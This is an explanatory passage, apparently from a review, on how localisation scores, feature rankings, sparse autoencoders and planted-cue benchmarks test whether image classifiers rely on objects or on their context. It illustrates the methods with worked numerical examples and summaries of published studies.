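Researchers use several other scores to compare a heat map with a marked object. The pointing game checks only whether the brightest pixel lies on the object. Intersection over union (IoU) keeps the pixels above some threshold, then divides the area that this region shares with the object by the area that the two cover together. Another score, which needs no threshold, is the share of the map's relevance that falls inside the object. Its names include relevance mass accuracy in *Extremal Contours* (2025) and energy-based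 pointing game in *Explaining What Machines See* (2025). *Extremal Contours* also uses relevance rank accuracy, which is the proportion of the *k* brightest pixels that lie on the object, where *k* is the number of pixels in the object.

The next table gives these scores for the first invented heat map, which has 30 units in the box and 70 outside. The brightest pixel is on the object. The box contains 500 of the brightest 1,000 pixels, 900 of the brightest 2,000 and 1,600 of the brightest 4,000.

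| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Brightest pixel in the box | Hit |
| Share of relevance inside | 30 / 100 | 0.30 |
| Rank accuracy | 900 / 2,000 | 0.45 |
| IoU, brightest 1,000 pixels | 500 / 2,500 | 0.20 |
| IoU, brightest 4,000 pixels | 1,600 / 4,400 | 0.36 |
| Compact IoU, brightest 1,000 pixels | 500 / 1,000 | 0.50 |
| Compact IoU, brightest 4,000 pixels | 1,600 / 4,000 | 0.40 |

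Lowering the threshold almost doubles the IoU, although the heat map hasn't changed. *SL-CBM* (2026) introduces the compact version because large highlighted regions can inflate the overlap. This version divides the shared area by the area of the highlighted region alone, so the score falls as the region spreads into the background. But a map with only one highlighted pixel gets a perfect score if that pixel is on the object.

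Scores also depend on details of the procedure. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) enlarges the object by 15 pixels on each side in the pointing game so that coarse heat maps are not at a disadvantage to fine ones. A box of 40 by 50 pixels then becomes 70 by 80, nearly three times as large, and more of the background counts as a hit. *Playing the network backward* (2026) ignores the sign of the relevance in its pointing game, so a boat's hull could score a hit by counting strongly against the label "boat". The same paper uses masks to measure the share inside the object, while the score's originators used boxes. A mask usually lowers the share because it excludes the background in the corners of the box.

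*Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) examined such choices systematically. The researchers derived a region, an outline, a box and a point from the same object mask, then compared heat maps with each of these using five kinds of score, with and without thresholds. They tested simple shapes and medical scans in two and three dimensions. The results depended on the combination, and the sensitivity to the threshold varied with both the score and the form of the heat map. They conclude that agreement with a marked object is not a fixed measure of an explanation's quality. An author making a claim about object features should therefore choose the score and the threshold before seeing the maps. Adding more scores doesn't always help, since some contain the same information. For example, the "background energy ratio" in their list is one minus the share inside the object.

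### Agreement with a mask and reliance on the object

Even a well-chosen score measures only where a heat map assigns relevance, not whether the classifier relies on those pixels. Some papers treat the two as the same. *Explaining What Machines See* interprets a high share of relevance inside the box as higher fidelity, and *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists the pointing game and IoU among the measures of fidelity. But if a classifier depends on water to recognize boats, a faithful heat map would score lower than a misleading one that highlighted the boat.

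Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested whether heat maps that localize the object better are also more faithful to the model. They trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour in 3,064 scan images from 233 patients. They then trained it again with an added penalty that encourages the heat map to change with the image when the image is flipped or cropped. The penalty doesn't use the tumour masks, but it raised the pointing-game score from 27.2 to 36.0 per cent and the share of relevance inside the tumour from 11.2 to 18.0 per cent.

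The researchers measured the network's reliance on the tumour by changing the images. When they restored pixels to a blank image, starting with the most relevant, the network's confidence rose faster after the new training, and the score improved from 0.73 to 0.78. When they deleted the most relevant pixels first, the score got worse, rising from 0.36 to 0.41 on a test where lower is better. A third test, which removed whole regions, gave 0.57 for both networks. The differences in the first two tests are smaller than the variation between groups of patients, and the researchers used only one random seed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reliance on the tumour stayed the same, but it gives no good reason to infer from the localisation scores that it improved.

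Both networks classified over 94 per cent of pituitary tumours correctly, with less than 6 per cent of the relevance inside the tumour. Earlier work showed that information outside the tumour, such as which slice of the head the image shows, can reveal the tumour type in this collection. The share may be low because the networks use such information, but small tumours would also lower it, because this score does not adjust for tumour size.

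Context can be enough for a classifier to label a picture correctly even when the heat map lies on the object. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) includes a picture of a parachutist in which the most relevant pixels lie on the canopy of the parachute. With only pixels of blue sky left, the classifier still gave the correct label with a confidence of 0.96. Nearly any localisation score would have rated this heat map highly. Either the canopy or the sky may be enough by itself, so the result doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the canopy. But the position of the relevant pixels was a poor guide to whether the classifier needed the object.

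Localisation scores also don't show which alternative label a feature rules out. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) criticises most measures of heat maps, including the pointing game, for neglecting this contrast between labels. Relevance on a dog's fur may explain why the classifier labelled the picture "dog" rather than "car", but not why it didn't choose "wolf". If the wolves in the training pictures stand in snow, the background could decide between "dog" and "wolf" even though most of the relevance lies on the animal.

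Deleting part of a picture and measuring the change in the classifier's score tests reliance more directly, but the result also depends on how much is deleted. In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026), people marked the regions that supported a label. Deleting those regions lowered the score much more than deleting random regions of the same area. However, masks that covered too much, or even the whole picture, could lower the score further while matching the marked regions less well. A large drop after deleting the object is therefore informative only when compared with the drop after deleting an equally large part of the background.

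## Checking the learned features of deep networks

The learned features of a deep network have no image patches of their own to draw, so researchers have to find out what each feature responds to before they can check whether it shows the object or its context. A heat map of the whole score doesn't help much, because it adds up the effects of all the features.

### How people label a learned feature

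A researcher ranks the features for one class, such as drakes (male ducks), and keeps the top few. For each feature, a program finds the pictures where its value is highest and overlays a heat map on them. In ResNet-50, the heat map comes from the feature's values at each position before the network averages them. People then judge from the pictures whether the highlighted pattern belongs to the object or its surroundings.

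The heat map can be ambiguous. In one example from *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021), it covers both a cougar and some wires. *Salient ImageNet* therefore adds another display, called a feature attack, in which a program alters the picture to raise the feature's value. For the cougar, the altered picture shows that the feature responds to the wires.

The choice of pictures also matters, because pictures from a single class have many things in common, only some of which affect the feature. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, therefore choose two classes that share a feature and show three pictures from each. Pictures of ducks and canoes, for instance, have little in common besides the water.

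The resulting label applies to a feature and a class together. A feature that responds to jets of water is a context feature for fireboats but an object feature for fountains.

### A shorter list of the same features

Wong and colleagues wanted a final layer with so few features per class that a person could inspect them all. They kept the features of a trained network and fitted new weights with the elastic net, which adds to the prediction error the penalty

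λ( ½(1 − α) Σβⱼ² + α Σ|βⱼ| )

This method combines the L2 and L1 penalties, as CRLR does, but doesn't balance the images. As λ falls, more features get a non-zero weight, which gives a series of classifiers ranging from one that uses no features to one that uses them all. The researchers chose the classifier with the fewest features among those whose accuracy on held-out images was at most 5 per cent below the best.

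They tested this on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and on Places-10, which has ten kinds of scene. One of the ImageNet networks was adversarially trained, meaning it learned from pictures altered slightly to make it fail. Such networks are less accurate, but people find their features easier to recognise. The table gives the percentage of test pictures that each classifier labelled correctly with all its features, with only the ten largest weights per class, and with only the remaining weights.

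| Network | Final layer | All features | Top ten only | Others only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | Ordinary | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| ImageNet, standard | Sparse | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | Ordinary | 61.2 | 29.0 | 34.7 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | Sparse | 60.0 | 45.8 | 19.8 |
| Places-10, standard | Ordinary | 83.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 |
| Places-10, standard | Sparse | 77.4 | 77.4 | 10.0 |

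On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough to limit the loss of accuracy to about two points. On Places-10, the loss was about six points.

With an ordinary layer, a list of the top features may reveal little about what the classifier relies on. On Places-10, the ten features with the largest weights did as well as all 2,048, but the classifier did nearly as well without those ten. A paper could therefore show ten convincing object features for a classifier that would give almost the same answers from the surroundings. This is much less likely with a sparse layer, because the features outside the top ten are of little use by themselves.

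A short list also helps people predict the classifier's scores. Wong and colleagues showed online workers five features and their weights for an unnamed class, and asked which of three pictures the classifier would score highest. The workers were right in 63 per cent of tasks with the sparse layer and 36 per cent with the ordinary one, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. They did better than chance even when the right picture came from another class. But the test doesn't separate object from context, since five features that all responded to chain-link fences would also make it easy to pick the picture with the fence.

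The researchers found such a feature for the class "ballplayer". When they edited a chain-link fence into a picture of something else, the sparse classifier changed its answer to "ballplayer". Adding water likewise changed its answer to "snorkel". Setting one feature to zero corrected over 30 per cent of the sparse classifier's errors on ImageNet. This is good evidence that single features affect its output, although each feature matters more when only 20 or 30 remain.

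The sparse layer changes only the weights. The features are the same as before, and one that responds to both a duck's head and water still responds to both. An invented example shows that the shorter list can even increase reliance on context. Suppose that

f₁ = head + water and f₂ = water

A classifier with weights of 1 and −1 responds only to the head, because f₂ acts as a suppressor variable. If few training pictures show water without a duck, f₂ improves the predictions only slightly, and the L1 penalty may remove it. The score then rises with the amount of water, even though the only feature left on the list has a heat map that is bright on the duck.

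Wong and colleagues asked workers to label the patterns in 1,000 pairs of classes for each classifier. With the sparse layer, the workers recognised a pattern more often and judged a smaller fraction of the patterns to be surroundings, so the penalty seems to have favoured object features in that network. The penalty did not exclude context, and the researchers did not treat all context as a fault. They describe a glass bottle in the background as a salient characteristic of the class "quill", alongside the texture of the feather.

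### Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi ranked features by their average contribution instead of their weight. For class *i* and feature *j*, the importance is

IVᵢⱼ = r̄ⱼ(i) × wᵢⱼ

where r̄ⱼ(i) is the mean value of the feature over the training pictures that the network assigns to the class, and wᵢⱼ is its weight. This avoids the problem in the invented dog classifier, where grass had a modest weight but supplied most of the score.

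They took the top five features for each of 232 ImageNet classes from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The classes included those on which several networks did best and worst. For each feature, five workers saw the five pictures that activated it most, with heat maps and feature attacks, next to a definition of the class and three other pictures of the object. The workers said whether the highlighted pattern was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, and gave a reason. The researchers called the feature "core" if most workers chose the main object and "spurious" if most chose one of the other answers.

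The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious, or 14 per cent. These features were spread over 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. Context features appeared at every rank, but more often in fourth and fifth place, so a longer list would probably have contained a larger share of them.

Because five pictures are a small basis for a label, Singla and Feizi checked the labels on more. For each spurious feature, they took the 65 pictures of the class that activated it most, about 5 per cent of the class, and asked workers to compare the top five of these with the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 features, most workers said that both sets of heat maps highlighted the same thing. This supports the labels for strongly activating pictures, but the check did not cover the other 95 per cent of the class, in which a feature may respond weakly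 to something else.

The researchers then measured how much standard networks depended on the labelled regions. They used each heat map as a mask m, with values between 0 and 1, and added random noise z to the picture x:

x + σ(z ⊙ m)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the noise at each pixel by the mask at that pixel. At σ = 0.25 a person can still see what the picture shows. They preferred noise to black patches because a network may fail simply because it has never seen black patches.

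A standard ResNet-50 labelled 95.4 per cent of the drake pictures correctly. Noise on any context region, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any object region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some context region reduced accuracy by at least 20 per cent more than noise on some object region. That count is generous because a single such pair of regions is enough for a class to be included.

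Across all the classes, noise on context reduced the accuracy of four standard networks about as much as noise on objects did. This looks surprising because only 14 per cent of the top features were context features. One reason is that the noise on context was tested on the pictures in which the context feature was strongest, which are more likely to include a drake in the middle of a lake than a drake on a path. The result therefore overstates how much the networks rely on context in an average picture, but it shows that a minority of context features can matter a great deal in some pictures.

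*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the masks to all 1,000 classes and tested 42 networks. Vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, were more sensitive to context than convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, was also highly sensitive to context when it classified pictures without further training.

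### Components, and pictures without the object

A ranking by average contribution can miss a context that appears in only some pictures of a class. Suppose a bird feeder adds 4 to the score for "hummingbird" but appears in only 15 per cent of that class's pictures. Its average contribution is 0.6, so it ranks below a feature that adds 1 in every picture. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for such cases by studying how contributions vary within a class.

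For a class *k*, they list the contribution of every feature to the score of a picture, ψ(x) = w ⊙ φ(x), where φ(x) holds the features and w their weights. They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these lists vary most between the training pictures of the class. If two features tend to rise together whenever a feeder is present, they end up in the same component. The contribution of component *l* to the score is

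αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × vₗ · (ψ(x) − ψ̄)

where vₗ is the direction and ψ̄ is the average list for the class. These contributions add up to the score, apart from a constant.

For each ImageNet class, the researchers took the 128 components with the most variation and generated a picture for each, starting from plain grey and changing the pixels to raise αₗ. They kept the ten components whose pictures the network assigned to the class most confidently. A researcher marked a component as spurious only if its generated picture mainly showed something other than the object, the five training pictures that activated it most all contained that thing, and the heat maps lay mostly off the object. A second person checked the marked components. This took about 45 seconds per class and left 322 spurious components in 233 classes.

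| Study | Features inspected | Judged spurious | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and Feizi | 1,160 single features, five per class | 160 (14%) | Most of five workers place the pattern off the object |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | 10,000 components, ten per class | 322 (3%) | Generated picture, training pictures and heat maps all show something else |

The percentages differ so much partly because they are based on different criteria. Neuhaus and colleagues looked for "harmful" features, which can trigger the label even when the object isn't in the picture. They didn't count context features that only add some confidence when the object is present.

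This method misses some features that a ranking by averages would find, and vice versa. If rails add 3 to the score in every picture of a train, they add nothing to the variation within the class, so their contribution is part of the constant and doesn't appear in any component. A search for context features should therefore use both rankings.

To confirm that the components mattered, the researchers looked for real photographs showing the context without the object. They sorted the nine million OpenImages pictures by αₗ and found feeders without hummingbirds, graffiti without freight cars and eucalyptus without koalas. Four networks labelled these pictures "hummingbird", "freight car" and "koala". Some pictures showed bees on the feeder, and the networks still answered "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class. Ordinary test accuracy would not reveal the error on empty feeders,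 because the test set contains no pictures of them.

The researchers then built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 object-free pictures for each of 100 components. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a network gives the class label a higher probability for a random test picture of the class than for a random object-free picture. An AUC of 1 means the network always separates the two. They also tried a repair, SpuFix, which removes the positive part of αₗ for each spurious component from the class score.

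| Network | Training pictures | AUC | AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-L CLIP | LAION-2B, a web collection | 0.912 | 0.914 |

Larger training sets reduced the problem, perhaps because ImageNet-21k has separate classes for things such as bird feeders. Classes such as "flagpole" remained strongly affected. The figures don't measure how often networks mislabel feeders in general, because the test set includes only pictures that at least two of four networks had already given the wrong label. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was one of the four and also supplied the ranking, which puts it at a disadvantage in the table.

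SpuFix changed predictions in the intended direction and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points in the adversarially trained network and by at most 0.1 in the others. Some of the correct answers it lost had relied on context, as with pictures labelled "puck" in which cropping had removed the puck. The gains were small for the strongest networks, but these may still rely on context more than the small gains suggest. The researchers found the components in one network and used the best-matching direction in each of the others, and the match may be poor. SpuFix also removes only what exceeds the class average, so a typical amount of context still influences predictions.

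Later work has applied the same idea to multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures. *SpurLens* (2025) has GPT-4 suggest 32 possible context cues for each of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, then measures how the models' accuracy in recognising the object varies with each cue. For alligators, the largest gap was 24.7 points for Llama 3.2, with lily pads as the cue, and 17.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, with water. The largest of 32 gaps would tend to be above zero even if no cue had any effect, so the smaller maximum gaps in the study are weak evidence that the cue matters.

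### Sparse autoencoders

The methods so far rank or combine the features that a network already has. A sparse autoencoder replaces them with a larger set, in the hope that each new feature responds to only one thing. In the duck example, it might learn one feature for the head and another for the water.

Researchers often apply it to vision transformers, which compute a long list of numbers for each patch of the picture. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used DINOv2, a transformer trained on unlabelled pictures, with 768 numbers per patch. The autoencoder approximates each list *a* by a sum

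a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂₀₀₀d₃₂₀₀₀

in which the directions d are the same for every patch and about eight of the amounts z are above zero. Training on 1.4 million ImageNet pictures adjusts the directions to make the approximation as close as possible. Each direction is then a feature, or "concept", and its amounts in the different patches form a heat map. The sums reproduced more than 88 per cent of the variation in the original numbers. Whatever influence the remainder has on a classifier will not appear in any ranking of the concepts.

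If a linear classifier has weights w, the effective weight of a concept is d · w. Fel and colleagues rank concepts by their average amount multiplied by this effective weight, which applies Singla and Feizi's rule to new features.

Many of the concepts important for classification fired everywhere except on the object. Fel and colleagues call them "Elsewhere" concepts and interpret them as learned negations, roughly "not the rabbit". These concepts are hard to sort into object or context because an annotator who saw the heat map would choose "background", even though the shape of the highlighted area depends on where the object is. More generally, the patch where a feature fires may not be what makes it fire. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found this for CLIP in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*.

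The features also depend on chance, because two autoencoders trained on the same network from different random starting values learn different features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, paired features from two such autoencoders by how closely their directions agreed, removed each from the network separately, and compared the effects on the output. In three settings with DINOv2 and SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP, the effects nearly matched for 12 to 70 per cent of the pairs. When Li shuffled the pairs, none matched. This suggests that some features reflect the network itself, but an author who shows that removing one "water" feature changes the output should repeat the test with another autoencoder. Fel and colleagues reduce the instability by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of lists that the network produced.

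### Naming concepts and removing them

People can't inspect 32,000 features by hand. CLIP represents words and pictures in the same form, so a program can name each feature after the closest word. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) names CLIP's autoencoder features this way and then trains a linear classifier on them. The result is a concept bottleneck model, which scores a picture for named concepts and computes the label from those scores alone. Its ranked list of concepts looks like an explanation in plain words, but it doesn't show where each concept is in the picture, because the scores are computed from a summary of the whole picture. *CFM* (2026) encodes each patch separately so that it can also produce a heat map.

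Names can also help to separate object concepts from context concepts. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) compares each concept with descriptions that combine a kind of bird and a background. If the closest descriptions share a background but name different birds, the method classes the concept as spurious and sets its amount to zero. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), either people or the language model GPT-3.5-turbo flags misleading concepts. The language model's instructions define a concept as spurious if it is not a physical or anatomical attribute of the object and may correlate with the label through bias in the data. The language model judges concepts by their names, so it would accept "webbed feet" even if the underlying feature responded mostly to water.

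Removing a feature shows whether it affects the output, regardless of how it has been labelled. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) forced one feature at a time to a chosen value in every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. A feature that spreads the probability evenly over n words scores 1/n. In one late layer, 1,322 of 12,000 features (11 per cent) scored above 0.10. The rest may have little influence, may act only in combination, or may represent something the vocabulary has no word for. Because the test used values so high that raising them further made no difference, it shows what a feature can do rather than what it does in an ordinary photograph.

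A more direct test of context uses Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Joseph and colleagues found features for the two backgrounds and suppressed them. CLIP then classified the birds better, so the background features had caused some of its errors. Suppressing features in the middle layers worked best.

This kind of improvement is easier to interpret alongside the reverse test. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) removes background concepts and, separately, bird concepts from a Waterbirds classifier, then measures accuracy in the worst group, such as waterbirds on land. If the concepts are sorted correctly, removing the background concepts should raise that accuracy and removing the bird concepts should lower it. If both removals had the same effect, we would learn little from the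 labels "bird" and "background" about what the concepts do.

Context features that have little effect individually may also have a strong effect together. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) examines the ten most relevant features of a ResNet-50 for each of 26 ImageNet classes and compares them with lists of valid and spurious concepts. For "ox", it also uses generated pictures of the spurious concepts. The network distinguished these from real test pictures of oxen less well when a picture combined several of the concepts. Removing features one by one could miss this effect, because the remaining context might be enough to keep the score high.

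*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares two ways of removing a feature. The first blurs the patch where the feature is strongest, or a three-by-three block of patches around it, and blurs a random region as a control. The second suppresses the feature inside the network without changing the image. The results can differ. If blurring the water in a duck photo changes the label but suppressing the water feature does not, the network probably has other features that respond to the same water, and removing one feature from the ranked list won't make it recognise a duck on land.

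## How a feature drawn on the object can still depend on context

Suppose the top five features drawn on a photograph of a dog all lie on the animal. The classifier may still depend on context, such as the lawn. A feature may respond to grass as well as fur, or its value may depend on pixels outside the marked spot. The box around the dog may contain grass. A feature may respond to something that happens to be on the dog, such as a collar. Or most of the score may come from features ranked too low to be drawn.

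### Features that respond in several places

A drawing often shows only the patch where a feature responds most strongly. Few visual words occur mainly on objects, so the same word probably occurs elsewhere in the picture. In an invented example, one word covers both fur and dry grass, which look alike to a descriptor that ignores colour. Of a photograph's 1,000 patches, 12 on the dog and 60 on the lawn are assigned to this word. If its weight is 10, the word contributes 0.72 to the score, and five-sixths of that comes from the lawn. If the same dog were in snow, the word would contribute only 0.12. Drawing just the best-matching patch, on the dog's back, would mark a correct location but mislead the reader by leaving out the lawn's contribution.

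Drawing every patch of the word would reveal the problem in this photograph, but not in a close-up with no grass. Counting how often the word appears in pictures of lawns without dogs is a better test, because it doesn't depend on how the author framed the dog.

Even named learned features, such as those in concept bottleneck models, can have the same fault. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that a component that predicts a concept well may also encode other information. If the "fur" score is slightly higher for fur on a lawn than for fur in snow, the final classifier can use the difference. The paper proposes penalizing any information beyond the concept itself during training. To check a model that is already trained, a researcher could collect pictures that all show fur and test whether the "fur" score predicts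 the background.

### Pixels beyond the marked spot

In a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, a unit computes its value from a small window of the layer below, often three positions wide. With windows of that size, a unit in the second layer depends on a region 5 pixels wide, and a unit after *n* such layers depends on a region 2n + 1 pixels wide. This region is the unit's receptive field, and a pixel outside it can't affect the unit.

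The pixels inside the field don't all count equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain this by counting the paths from each pixel to the unit. Along one row of pixels, the numbers of paths are

- 1, 1, 1 after one layer
- 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 after two layers
- 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1 after three layers

and with more layers they approach a bell curve. If all weights are equal and each window is *k* positions wide, the standard deviation of the curve is

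σ = √(n(k² − 1) / 12)

The influence therefore spreads in proportion to √n, while the receptive field grows in proportion to n. The next table shows the formula's results for windows three positions wide.

| Layers | Width of the receptive field | Width within two standard deviations of the centre | Share of the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41 pixels | 15 pixels | 36% |
| 80 | 161 pixels | 29 pixels | 18% |

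In networks with random weights, Luo and colleagues measured a width that grew roughly as n to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. Subsampling, which skips positions between layers, widens the effective field, and training tends to widen it too. Shortcuts that carry values past some layers narrow it. ResNet-50 uses both subsampling and shortcuts, so the predicted formula doesn't give its width.

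The result partly supports the visual check, since the pixels near the centre of a unit's field usually matter most. But if influence follows a bell curve, a square that extends two standard deviations in each direction leaves out about 9 per cent of it. The measure is also a derivative, which describes the effect of a very small change to a single pixel. Replacing a lawn with snow changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, and their small effects can add up.

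Networks built to be readable have this weakness too. ProtoPNet, a prototype network, compares parts of a new picture with typical parts it learned in training and highlights the region that matches. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) points out that such networks compute the similarity in a late layer, where a match often depends on pixels outside the highlighted region. The paper proposes measures of this misalignment and a method to compensate for it. If a researcher keeps a highlighted beak, for example, and changes everything else in the picture, the beak's similarity score should stay the same.

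Even the highlighted pixels may not match in the way a viewer assumes. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, misled ProtoPNet's comparisons with specially designed noise and with JPEG compression artefacts. These artefacts can depend on where a picture comes from. If most dog pictures came from a website that compressed its files heavily, a match on the dog's nose could partly reflect the website's compression.

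Similar doubts apply to concept bottleneck models. Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, applied explanation methods to the concepts these models learn and found that the concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the images. This evidence is indirect, because an explanation method can itself mark the wrong pixels.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) tests whether a concept's score depends only on the part of the picture where the concept belongs, and concludes that in ordinary concept bottleneck models it generally does not. One cause is that training pictures may contain too few combinations of concepts. If every bird with a yellow beak also has black wings, a network can learn to score "yellow beak" from the wings, just as it can learn to score "dog fur" from the lawn. The paper recommends large datasets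 with varied combinations of concepts, and smaller models where possible. It tested only two real datasets, so it is uncertain how common the problem is elsewhere.

### Background in the box and marks on the object

Counting the grass inside a dog's bounding box as part of the dog can change the conclusion drawn from a heat map. In another invented example, the map assigns 35 units of relevance to the dog, 25 to that grass and 40 to the rest of the lawn. The object's share of the relevance is 60 per cent when measured with the box, but 35 per cent when measured with a mask of the dog's outline. A large gap between the two figures shows that the box measure is counting context as part of the object. An author with no masks could paint over the background inside the box in a few dozen pictures and see how far the classifier's scores fall.

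A mask doesn't help when the misleading cue is on the object. Suppose doctors at a clinic often draw ink marks on the skin beside moles that worry them. A classifier can then recognise many cancers by the ink. A box drawn around the mole may well contain the ink, and so will a mask if the annotators outlined the whole area of skin. The feature is on the annotated object and predicts the label in this clinic, but it is spurious because the ink is not part of what makes the mole cancerous.

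Some accidental cues have no particular location in the image. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite a network that was supposed to detect hip fractures but relied on the type of scanner. If a scanner affects the contrast of the whole image, it changes how the bone looks too, so a heat map centred on the bone would look reassuring even if the network was relying on the scanner. Pictures of the same patient with and without ink, or from two scanners, would reveal the dependence. But a researcher has to suspect the cue before collecting such pairs, and needs medical knowledge to judge whether it is spurious.

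### Evidence below the end of the list

Suppose five object features contribute 0.5 each to the score for "dog", for a total of 2.5. Another 200 features respond to the context and contribute 0.02 each, for a total of 4.0. The top five features are all object features, and each contributes 25 times as much as any context feature, yet 62 per cent of the positive evidence comes from the context.

With a constant of −3, the score is 3.5 and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 97 per cent. Removing the context features lowers the score to −0.5 and the probability to 38 per cent, so the classifier no longer labels the image "dog". If the object features are removed instead, the score is 1.0 and the probability is 73 per cent, which still produces the label "dog".

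A slightly longer list would not help much. The top ten would include five context features, but together these contribute only 0.1, so a reader would probably dismiss them. The list would need 130 features before its context features contributed as much in total as its object features.

How much this matters in a new setting depends on what the 200 features respond to. If they all respond to grass, which can happen when a penalty spreads weight evenly over correlated features, they will all be absent when the background is snow. If they respond to many unrelated details and half of them are present in the new picture, the score is 1.5 and the classifier still classifies it correctly.

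The author can detect the problem by reporting the listed features' share of the score, here 2.5 out of 6.5, or 38 per cent. Another test is to remove the listed features and measure the classifier's accuracy with the rest, as Wong and colleagues did for their scene classifiers. For CRLR, the published pictures show five words out of 500, and the paper reports neither their share of the score nor the accuracy without them.

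Decisions that mix object and context seem to be common. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) explains networks' behaviour with sets of concepts and checks whether each concept is relevant. Many of the explanations were only partly plausible because they combined relevant concepts with spurious ones, such as water for ships. VGG's explanations were the least plausible, but the paper suggests that the step that translates VGG's features into concepts may be at fault.

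### Planting a cue in the training pictures

With ordinary photographs, no one knows in advance which pixels a classifier relies on, so a wrong heat map can go unnoticed. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes this danger as confirmation bias, because people tend to accept a map that highlights the object even though the network may be using something else. Researchers have planted context cues to find out how often explanations reveal them.

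For *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) made 100,000 pictures by pasting ten kinds of object, including dogs, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every kind of object appeared in every kind of scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The scene network was right on 94.0 per cent of the pictures with objects and 95.5 per cent of the same scenes without them, so the objects did not help it. A good explanation should therefore treat a dog as less important to the scene network than to the object network.

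Grad-CAM distinguished the two networks best among the heat maps. TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user defines with example pictures, did slightly better. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient map that passes back only positive signals, did poorly. When Yang and Kim trained more networks for which the dog mattered to varying degrees, the dog's edges remained visible in all the guided backpropagation maps.

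In a stricter test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a dog so that it still looked like a dog, but adding it to a scene left the network's output almost unchanged. In over 80 per cent of the pictures, most of the heat-map methods still gave that region much more relevance once the dog was there. Only Grad-CAM and the plain gradient usually avoided this. Visual checks are therefore less reliable, because a map can highlight an object that has almost no effect on the classifier. The adjusted dogs are artificial, and Yang and Kim accept that results on their dataset may not carry over to natural photographs, but they argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones.

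In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on images in which they had placed every bird against sky and every dog against bamboo forest. The network then classified 97 per cent of empty skies and forests as the animal paired with that background. The researchers applied 15 kinds of heat map and compared each map with an ideal one that marks only the background, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

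The researchers conclude that the maps revealed the background, but the strength of this conclusion depends on which ideal map they used. When the ideal map gave equal relevance to the whole background, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of the smoothed gradient scored below 0.1. When the ideal map followed the relevance that each method gave to the background alone, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and those two variants scored highest.

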